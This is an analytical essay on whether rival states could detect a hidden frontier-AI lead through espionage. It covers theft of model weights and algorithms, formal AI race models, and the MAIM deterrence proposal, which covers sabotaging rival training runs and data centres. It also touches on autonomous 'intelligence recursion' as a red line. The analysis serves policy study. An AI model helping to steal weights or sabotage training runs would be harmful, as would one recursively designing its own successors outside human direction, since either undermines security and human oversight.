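# Espionage by rival states as a way of detecting secret AI progress

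## What espionage can reveal about a hidden AI lead

Espionage is one way a state might learn that a rival has built much stronger artificial intelligence (AI) than it shows. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop many of the most capable systems, and governments increasingly treat that work as a matter of national power. A company or state that pulled well ahead could have good reasons to keep quiet about it. If it did, it would have a *covert lead*, an advantage in AI capability that it has not disclosed and rivals have not recognised.

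Spies can discover that a hidden AI lead exists, which is *detection*. They can also steal something that helps their own side catch up. *Erosion* occurs when that side uses it to narrow the gap. Either can happen without the other, though discussions of "AI espionage" usually treat them as one. An intelligence service may learn from one overheard remark that a laboratory is a year ahead, and be no closer to matching it. A thief may copy a training method and build better models with it without ever realising how far ahead the victim was.

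The difference between detecting a lead and eroding it also matters for policy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Security in that world has to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for governments to see each other's progress. Spying would have to reveal a lot about a lead without eroding it much, and nobody has shown that a laboratory can calibrate its security that precisely.

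### How a lead could stay hidden

The simplest way to hide an AI lead is to build a model and not release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Companies already do this for months at a time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech tool, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that his company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out.

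The motive in those cases was largely caution. Stix and colleagues expect a stronger motive to take over once a model can do the work of AI researchers, because the model may then be worth more inside the company than on sale, and selling it would give competitors the same help. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it won't release anything it builds before then. These examples are a biased sample because they include only cases that somebody eventually disclosed and leave out any lead that stayed hidden.

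Claude Mythos Preview is the best-dated example from 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version on February 24. Anthropic published the card on April 7, and even then gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The company described a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic's staff had therefore worked for about six weeks with a system well beyond anything the company had on sale.

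The secret came out even sooner than that. On March 26, day 30, outsiders found a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). From then on, Mythos was unreleased but publicly known, so it was no longer a covert lead.

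By late 2026, it had become normal for companies to have models that outsiders knew about but that had not been released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Sources said that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models inside for good. Rivals can learn this much from the press, but not how large the gap is or what the models are doing all day.

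Progress in software also helps to hide a lead, because it requires no new construction. Amodei estimated that better methods cut the cost of a given level of model intelligence by about a factor of four a year. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its chips and budget fixed for two years would end up with the equivalent of sixteen times the hardware, but an analyst counting data centres in satellite photographs would see no change.

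But rivals' methods improve too, so a laboratory gains a lead only by improving faster than they do. If one laboratory improves sixfold a year while its rivals improve fourfold, it is ahead by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 2.25 after two. Building a large covert lead in software therefore takes either a long time or a breakthrough.

Rival states can still learn a good deal from hardware. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Barnett and Scher think visibility into rival projects is probably high as long as this remains true, though they warn that it could change. An observer who finds a building full of chips can judge how much a laboratory could do, but learns little about what it has done.

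Law adds some visibility, though mostly for regulators. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the law does not specify what developers must disclose about the deployments themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear enough that a working internal system could escape the rules entirely. For a foreign intelligence service, the main effect of such reporting may be that it can also look for evidence in a regulator's files.

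### What a spy can take

A laboratory's secrets come in very different sizes, and the size decides much of the rest.

| What the spy takes | Size | How hard to take | Does it reveal a lead? | Does it help to close one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files | Hard | Yes, once the thief runs and tests the model | Yes, and quickly, for a rival with enough chips |
| Algorithmic secrets | A few lines of code to a few pages | Easier | Partly | Yes, but the rival must still train a model |
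| Status information | A sentence | Easiest | Yes, if the listener believes it | Hardly |

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief has to move all of that out of a guarded network before anyone notices. Security levels describe how well laboratories guard against this. A rival that runs the stolen model can get proof of its abilities by measuring them directly, without relying on anyone's claims.

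Even so, the thief may not have the latest version of the model. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and a rival that tested an early one could be wrongly reassured.

How much stolen weights help a rival catch up depends on the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who campaigns for much tighter security, conceded in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not help China much. He feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, since a rival could immediately use it to help build the next one. Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that a state that wants to reach the frontier has to steal a model while it is still internal, because a state that waits for the release remains a follower.

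*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods for training or running models. Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and said that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. An employee can leave with such a secret memorized. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He thought the methods together were worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to a rival. He made that estimate as an advocate in 2024 by extrapolating from efficiency gains of roughly threefold a year, and it could be far too high or far too low.

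A stolen method is hard to interpret as evidence of a lead. The rival's engineers must test it to learn whether it works, and even if it does, they can't infer from it what its owner has built. They may also find that they already had the method.

*Status information* is knowledge of how capable a rival's systems are and what the rival plans, without the means to copy anything. Charnock and colleagues listed facts that developers ought to disclose about internal models: how they score on tests of research skill, how their abilities differ from those of public models, what share of the company's computing they use, and how long they work without human steering. A spy could use the same list to decide what to collect. The paper acknowledges part of this problem, noting that early knowledge of a new training run is sensitive business information, and recommends that developers give the more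 sensitive answers privately to regulators and auditors.

The Mythos leak consisted almost entirely of status information. Readers of the draft learned that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it considered the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, and that it planned a cautious rollout. They learned nothing that would help them build such a model, so a rival could at most respond to the news by trying harder.

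### The channels

*Human sources* are people with access who pass information to an intelligence service, knowingly or not. They are the only channel through which the service can ask follow-up questions. *Network intrusion* means breaking into a laboratory's computers. Delaney and Acharya recount that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. *Intercepted communications* are calls, messages and stray signals that a service picks up from outside, for example from an engineer's hacked phone.

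*Suppliers and customers* see parts of the picture through their normal work. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, early-access customers were already trying it, and outside testers, including government organisations, also received the model for evaluation. Finally, anyone can send *queries to public models*, and a rival can also train its own model on the answers (distillation). Queries only test what a company has released, so they reveal only the minimum of what it can do.

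Mistakes also occasionally open internal models to outside queries. In July 2025, a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone who found that access in time could presumably have tested the models directly without stealing their weights.

### The chain that detection must complete

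Detecting a hidden AI lead through espionage requires five things. Someone must have access to the evidence, understand what they see, and report it. Someone with the power to act must then receive the report in time and believe it.

Thousands of people currently have access, if the estimate is roughly right. A laboratory that took secrecy seriously could limit access to fewer people, but researchers who cannot talk to each other work more slowly.

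**Understanding** is hard because the developers themselves are often unsure what they have. Amodei told his audience at the Council that nobody knows what a model can do until a million people have used it. In the early weeks of Mythos, staff made several specific claims that the model had delivered major research contributions on its own. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a passage from Anthropic's card saying that, on closer inspection, such claims "have not held up". A spy in the building that month could have accurately reported what excited colleagues were saying and still sent home a false alarm.

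**Reporting** requires a person with a motive and a safe way to pass on the information. Most insiders who see a lead don't work for a foreign service. Some will describe their employers' unreleased models to an outsider when they are worried enough, as the people who talked to Mills did. But those people chose a journalist and talked about danger in general terms, so their example is weak evidence that a foreign service could get them to hand over test results.

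**Belief** is a problem with information that is easy to steal. AI companies have every reason to boast, so a written claim of a great advance is weak evidence of one. The leaked Mythos draft was promotional copy for a planned launch. Nolan settled the matter by asking Anthropic, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company considered the model "a step change". An intelligence service with a stolen draft cannot ask the company. It has to weigh the risk of a false alarm, in which it reports a lead that does not exist, against the risk of a missed detection, in which it dismisses a real one. Stolen model weights would remove the doubt, but they are the hardest thing to get.

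Whether a report arrives in **time** depends on how long the lead lasts. If a report takes three months to get from a source to a head of government, one on GPT-4 would have arrived halfway through the model's six months of internal use, and one on Mythos almost seven weeks after Anthropic publicly announced it.

A chain of five fairly reliable links can still be unreliable. As an invented example, if each link holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). More spies help, up to a point. With two sources whose chains are entirely separate, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 55 percent.

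But sources who serve the same government usually share the last two links, because the same few officials must believe their reports and the same bureaucracy must deliver them. Two sources then give a 49 percent chance of success, and adding more cannot raise it above 64 percent, the chance that the officials believe a report and receive it in time (0.8 times 0.8). On these assumptions, a state that already has a few well-placed people inside a rival's laboratory would gain more from better analysts than from another recruit.

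## Race models: what knowing a rival's progress does

If all five links hold and a government learns exactly how far its rival has got, it has less reason to panic over rumours. But in the best-known formal model of an AI race, disaster is often more likely when the competitors know more about each other.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Their model has only a few parts:

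- *Capability* (x) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it, and every value from 0 to a maximum μ is equally likely.
- *Safety* (s) runs from 0 to 1 and is the only thing a team chooses. If the team wins, s is the probability that its AI works as intended, and 1 − s is the probability of a disaster.
- *Score* is x − s, and the highest score wins.
- *Enmity* (e) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

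A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety altogether. That point often changes who wins when the maximum μ is 1, but rarely when μ is 10.

Each team chooses its safety level once, and the paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. The two-team version is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Three states of knowledge

In the no-information case, neither team knows even its own capability. This resembles the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their funding and staff but not how hard AI was or which route led there. Both teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains ε·es/μ. The reduction also lowers its expected payoff by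 ε/2, because disaster is now slightly more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e). If this value exceeds 1, both teams choose full safety.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's (*private information*), the same balancing, done for each level of capability, gives s = x/(1 + e). A strong team expects to win, so it can be careful, while a weak team takes risks. The stronger team always wins under this rule, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak.

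With *public information*, both teams know both capabilities, and their safety choices depend on the gap in capability, Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the follower can still win by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader, knowing this, keeps its safety at or below Δ/e. A leader with a wide margin can be perfectly safe, but one with a narrow margin has to give up nearly all its precautions, however capable it is.

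If e = 1 and μ = 2, and two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, the risk of disaster depends only on what the teams know. With no information, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. With private information, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.7, the stronger team wins by 0.8 to 0.7, and the risk is 20 percent. With public information, the leader lowers its safety to 0.2 because the gap in capability is 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent.

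Had the weaker team's capability been 0.4 instead, publicity would have helped. The gap would be 1.2, the leader could afford full safety, and the risk would fall from 20 percent to zero. So the overall effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. At these settings three pairs in four have a gap below 1, and the risk among them averages 56 percent. The rest carry no risk, which brings the average down to 42 percent. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these averages for two teams:

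| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The middle row shows the danger of public information most clearly. When capability matters a great deal, private information is dangerous only if both teams are weak, while public information is dangerous whenever the two are close. Both situations are rare, but the second is much less so. In the bottom row, where the rivals are on better terms and cutting corners gives a large advantage, public information is safer than private. Total ignorance is never worse than either, but intelligence services can't bring it about, because it would require their own government to know nothing about its own laboratories.

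### Adding luck

In that model the higher score wins for certain, even if the margin is a thousandth of a point. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, made the players two states, and let luck into the result. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

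where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The new quantity m is *decisiveness*, or how reliably a better score turns into victory. A state ahead by 0.2 wins about 60 percent of the time if m is 2, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

The case for secrecy is weaker when luck plays a larger part in the race. When decisiveness (m) is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even closely matched states that know they are close have little reason to do it. A state that doesn't know its rival's progress is slower to stop cutting corners. It may be a weak state cutting corners in the hope of catching up, and if luck matters enough, it may win. In the paper's main simulation (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is above that.

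The harm may also fade when m is very large. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the older one, whose formulas give about 49.5 percent in both cases for the same settings. In this example, then, openness is harmful when the race is fairly decisive but chance still affects the outcome.

Decisiveness can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to early work on the atomic bomb, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American work had become fast, expensive and secret. If AI follows the same course, an accurate report on a rival could ease the race while nobody knows which methods work, but intensify it once everyone is scaling up the same one.

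The paper also offers a historical case for each combination of gap size and knowledge. Sputnik is its example of a small gap made public. The Soviet launch in October 1957 shocked Washington into speeding up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent, and an American satellite followed four months later. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme is the example of a small gap kept private, and it set off no such race. The four cases illustrate the mechanism, but they are a weak test of it because they were chosen by people who already knew the outcomes.

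### Detection and erosion

Detection changes what rivals believe and erosion changes what the follower can do, and the two-team case shows what each does to the risk. Keep the leader at 1.6 and enmity at 1, and let the follower begin at 0.4:

| | Follower stays at 0.4 | Follower steals its way to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's capability | 20% | 20% |
| Both know | 0% | 80% |

Knowledge alone removes the danger, because both sides can see that the follower is too far behind to catch up. Theft alone has no effect here, because a leader that has noticed nothing carries on as before. The 80 percent arises only when the two are combined.

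*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing model weights might still deprive a leader of a substantial part of its lead.

The table leaves out the usual case in espionage, where only one side knows its rival's progress. Neither paper works through this case, but the older model's rules determine the outcome if the target suspects nothing. Suppose the follower, at 1.4, has a spy, and the leader, at 1.6, does not know about it. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, as it would with private information, and scores 0.8. The follower anticipates this, lowers its own safety to just under 0.6, and wins. The risk is 40 percent, double what it would have been without the spy.

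A spy working for the leader has the opposite effect. Knowing that its rival will score only 0.7, the leader can raise its own safety to almost 0.9 and still win, and the risk halves to 10 percent. Averaged over all possible pairs at these settings, the risk is 33 percent with no spy, 17 percent if the state with the spy is ahead, and 50 percent if it is behind. A state whose spies discover a rival's covert lead is by definition behind, so in this model its spying leaves everyone else worse off.

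Theft is harder to judge than the table suggests, because models disagree about whether close races are more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk with public information is 1 − Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the rivals and e is their enmity, so at full enmity a theft that shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the risk from 20 to 70 percent. The danger is smaller when luck matters more to who wins, because even equally capable rivals then choose a fair amount of safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a moderately hostile laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a theft that closes the gap would lead to a second dangerous deployment. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by the same three researchers as finding that a wider gap is riskier when enmity is high, because a bitter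 rival that is far behind may see a reckless gamble as its only chance. In that case, stealing the leader's technology would make the rival less reckless.

A state that steals a rival's AI also adds risk. The basic models assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which is hard to believe if a second state is running a copy. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well, it rose, partly because each side now bore less of the harm from its own carelessness.

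A state that discovers a theft will probably be more hostile to the thief, and in all of these models enmity raises the risk. In the older model with public information and μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the average risk from 42 to 67 percent. Knowledge that a leader shares willingly may do more to reduce risk than stolen knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard promises to give up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, whereas a laggard that steals knowledge makes no such promise.

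### What happens when states can react

In both race models, each side chooses only once. Real laboratories adjust every week, and some of their leaders say they would slow down if others did. When rivals can respond to each other, knowing a rival's progress can help a state restrain itself on condition that its rival does the same, a use of knowledge that the older models leave out.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would ruin both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. If the news is delayed, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues unaware. Once the average delay passes a certain length, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is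 certain.

Faster detection can backfire when each firm has some suspicion that the other will never stop. It means a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops first, so a moderate improvement in detection can prevent an early stop that a larger improvement would restore.

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can speed up or slow down at will but see each other's progress only after a fixed lag. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms that agree to *pace* keep level with it. A firm that breaks the agreement can race in secret until the lag runs out. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, that firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At low risk, nothing can sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the lag is short enough, and at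 high risk it can survive any lag.

A spy could shorten that lag, which is the strongest argument for espionage in any of these models. But pacing holds because anyone tempted to cheat expects the rival to find out. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators inside the laboratory, where everyone knows they are present. A secret agent does not deter cheating until the agent's intelligence service reveals what it knows, and that may expose the source. Deterrence by sabotage, as in the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), has the same problem.

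### Wrong reports and cheap safety

The public-information case also assumes that everyone's information is correct. In the two-team example, if the leader receives a false report that a rival at 0.4 has reached 1.4, and takes it for common knowledge, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. The risk rises from 20 to 80 percent, even though the rival is still at 0.4.

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of them by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the United States learned its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the same thing could happen with AI, because the mere perception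 that a rival is months from a breakthrough could unsettle governments and lead them to act on rumour.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still makes the long-standing assumption that highly general AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. This is plausible for months of testing before a release, but less so for work that makes a system do what its operators ask, because an AI that ignores instructions isn't much use to a military either. To the extent that safety work also improves performance, a narrow lead is no reason to abandon it.

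The risk also depends on how far states would cut safety. The teams in Armstrong's model can cut it to zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a racing state stays at 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a complete moratorium. If 0.85 were the minimum in the two-team case, nothing a spy revealed could raise the risk above 15 percent.

### Where the intelligence service is missing

Neither race model includes an intelligence service. Both start from a fixed assumption about what each side knows and derive how it behaves. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage as one way that capabilities might become public, and leave a model in which states can spy to future work. The models therefore can't be used to estimate whether a spy would find a covert lead, how long the report would take to arrive, or whether a minister would believe it.

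These models also represent capability as a single number. An intelligence service is more likely to collect an engineer's complaint, an order for chips and part of a slide deck, some of which the rival may have planted. Most of the service's job is estimating the gap from such evidence, and the models assume that estimate has already been made.

No one can yet measure the quantities that determine whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer. In the simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same accurate report makes a race safer if decisiveness is 5 and more dangerous if it is 7, and they concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

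## Deterrence theory: whether states can see enough to act

A government that discovers a rival's AI lead can try to sabotage the rival's project as well as adjust its own precautions, which is the only response the race models allow. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on that possibility and called it *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). They argue that states have little reason to make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI if they all expect their rivals to sabotage it.

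Deterrence is meant to prevent any single state from gaining sole control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it might design weapons that make nuclear deterrence useless, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure the others. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured if America said its system was for peaceful use.

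MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a missile attack, which is easy to detect. MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival finishes its AI project, so states must notice when the rival is getting close. Espionage is therefore the first step on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Intelligence agencies learn what they can about a rival's projects, and insiders or hackers may then secretly spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power come next, and physical strikes come last. The paper also proposes inspections, so that states would not have to rely on espionage alone.

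### What a state would have to see

The clearest candidate that Hendrycks and his co-authors give for a red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, as it already does.

That distinction is hard to observe from outside. A data centre uses the same chips and much the same electricity whether people direct the experiments or the AI does, so satellite images don't show which is happening. To find out, a rival needs status information, such as how long the models work without human steering. The change may also be gradual, in which case a source would be unable to say which day the recursion began.

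Critics of MAIM have focused on this weakness. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, calls the theory's red lines "unclear and unmonitorable". *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

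The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest version of the objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks states would both raise false alarms and miss real advances. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and the United States wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead in AI. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. In his example of a missed advance, American agencies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

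Arnold gives several reasons to expect such errors. States mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but a leap could come from better algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data. His main evidence is that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials. States also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, and more in allied countries.

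Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, because American companies have lax security and operate in an open society. Chinese companies release more of their models openly, which helps American analysts, but they work closely with a state that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If he is right, China can see more of American AI progress than the United States can see of China's, and a shared rule that both sides will sabotage whatever looks dangerous would work very differently for the two countries.

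Speed makes these problems worse. A state that suspects an imminent breakthrough can wait for better information or attack at once. If it thinks a rival may attack it on suspicion, it has more reason to strike early. Arnold expects each side to work out the other's reasoning, so uncertainty alone could push both towards a first strike, even if neither was close to superintelligence.

### The defenders' reply

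Hendrycks and Khoja replied the following month. They agreed with much of Arnold's essay, including that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to early or mistaken escalation. But they wrote that this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Both essays appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine edited by Hendrycks and funded by the Center for AI Safety, which he founded.

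This is a fair defence of the policy. States already have a motive for sabotage, and their intelligence services will spy on each other's AI work anyway. Agreed warnings and graduated steps might make mistakes less deadly than improvisation would. But the reply doesn't show that a state could detect a covert lead in time. Even if MAIM is better than the alternatives, it can still fail if each side sees only part of the other's work.

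David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that this leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

How much time a government has to respond to a recursion lasting "months to years" depends on the speed of intelligence work as well as the speed of AI. With the three-month reporting delay used earlier, a two-year recursion would leave the government 21 months to confirm the report and act, and a six-month recursion would leave it three months. A two-month recursion would end a month before the report arrived.

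They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But that uncertainty is about how Washington would respond, which weakens deterrence less than uncertainty about whether the forbidden act has happened. An attack that blacked out the country would be obvious, whereas a recursion inside a private company might not be.

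Their best answer to the problem of error is the escalation ladder. A state could begin with mild interventions, watch how the rival reacted, and escalate only if the rival continued. In their view, a rival that hardened its project and refused all transparency would amply confirm its hostile intent. How much a mild intervention helps, and how strongly such a refusal indicates hostile intent, depend on how uncertain the state was to start with.

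### What a single report is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much one spy's report should change a government's estimate of the chance that a rival has a covert lead. Suppose its analysts put that chance at 5 percent. They have a source in the rival laboratory who would report a lead 60 percent of the time if there were one, and 10 percent of the time if there were none, for example after misreading a boast or a planted document.

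In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real lead, and the source would report 30 of those. It would also report a lead in 95 of the 950 situations without one. The government would therefore receive 125 reports, of which 30, or 24 percent, would be true. A report makes a lead almost five times as likely as before, but about three in four reports would still be false.

Whether to act also depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of a lead, L the loss that sabotage would prevent if the lead is real, and M the harm that it would do if the lead is not. Sabotage is worthwhile on average when

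p × L > (1 − p) × M

or, put another way, when L is more than (1 − p)/p times as large as M. The last column of the table gives that multiple.

| What the government hears | Calculation | Probability of a lead | L must exceed M by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | starting estimate | 5% | 19 |
| One source, who reports no lead | (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9) | 2.3% | 43 |
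| One source, who reports a lead | (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) | 24% | 3.2 |
| Two independent sources, only one of whom reports a lead | (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9) | 12% | 7.1 |
| Two independent sources, who both report a lead | (0.05 × 0.6²) / (0.05 × 0.6² + 0.95 × 0.1²) | 65% | 0.5 |

At a probability of 24 percent, the sensible response is usually to investigate further. A government can send more questions to its source, check other evidence or warn the rival privately. These steps do little harm if the report is wrong, whereas bombing a data centre does a great deal. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for a ladder of responses, because the mild steps are justified at probabilities where the severe ones are not.

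At a 65 percent probability that the rival has a lead, an attack can be worthwhile even though it would do more harm than it prevented if the report were false. But about one time in three, the government would be attacking a rival with no lead. If the source reports nothing, the probability falls to 2.3 percent, which is reassuring but far from proof, because the source misses four leads in ten.

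A government that is frightened enough of losing the race may attack whatever its spies report. If it believes that losing would be 100 times worse than a mistaken attack, it should attack even after the source has reported nothing, because 100 is more than 43. At a ratio of 30, it would attack on its starting estimate but hold back after the source reports nothing, so the spy prevents an attack. At a ratio of 2, it would need two reports before attacking. Arnold's fear of a first strike is therefore most justified when leaders regard a rival's superintelligence as the end of their state, as MAIM's defenders expect them to.

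All of this assumes that sabotage works, and MIRI doubts that it would deny the rival much progress. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping a real lead, L is half as large and the government needs correspondingly better evidence before attacking.

The 65 percent figure also depends on the two sources being independent. If two engineers heard the same rumour, they count as one source, and the probability stays at 24 percent. Partial overlap weakens the evidence almost as much. If a false report from one source came with a false report from the other half the time, while their true reports remained independent, two reports would raise the probability only to 27 percent.

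Secrecy inside the laboratory also weakens the evidence. Suppose the rival restricts access so tightly that the source would notice a real lead only 20 percent of the time, but false rumours circulate as before. A report then raises the probability of a lead from 5 percent to just 9.5 percent, and silence lowers it to 4.5 percent, so a spy who is still in place and filing reports provides little evidence either way.

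The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of laboratories watched. If a government had one such source in each of the dozen American laboratories that Arnold counts, and no laboratory had a covert lead, there would be a 72 percent chance of at least one false report (1 − 0.9^12). An agency that watches many laboratories therefore has to require stronger evidence before raising the alarm about any one of them, so it will miss more real leads.

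The same reasoning applies to a rival's refusal to open up. Suppose that 90 percent of laboratories with a covert lead would harden their data centres under pressure, and that 60 percent of those without one would too, because they also fear thieves and saboteurs. Seeing a laboratory harden its data centres would then raise the estimated probability that it has a lead from 5 percent to a little over 7 percent. Hardening would provide Hendrycks and Khoja's "ample confirmation" only if laboratories without a lead worried much less about foreign saboteurs than seems likely.

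### Observation exposes both sides

Better observation would improve all these numbers, but the observed state has to tolerate it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the shortage of arms-control agreements to a conflict between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to reassure a rival that the other side is complying, but what it reveals may also help the rival attack or overtake that side. Where no level of monitoring can reassure one side without endangering the other, both keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

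This trade-off is awkward for AI because the model itself is both the best proof of a lead and what would do most to erode that lead if a rival obtained it. A hacker who can read a laboratory's training logs may be close to being able to copy its methods or corrupt its models. Arnold thinks that espionage intended to keep the peace could also speed up the spying state's own AI programme.

MAIM's defenders accept some of this exposure because they want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other. They advise states against hardening AI development in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. They even suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, the leader gives up some of its lead to avoid being attacked, which a company that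 has spent billions of dollars on a model may not want to do.

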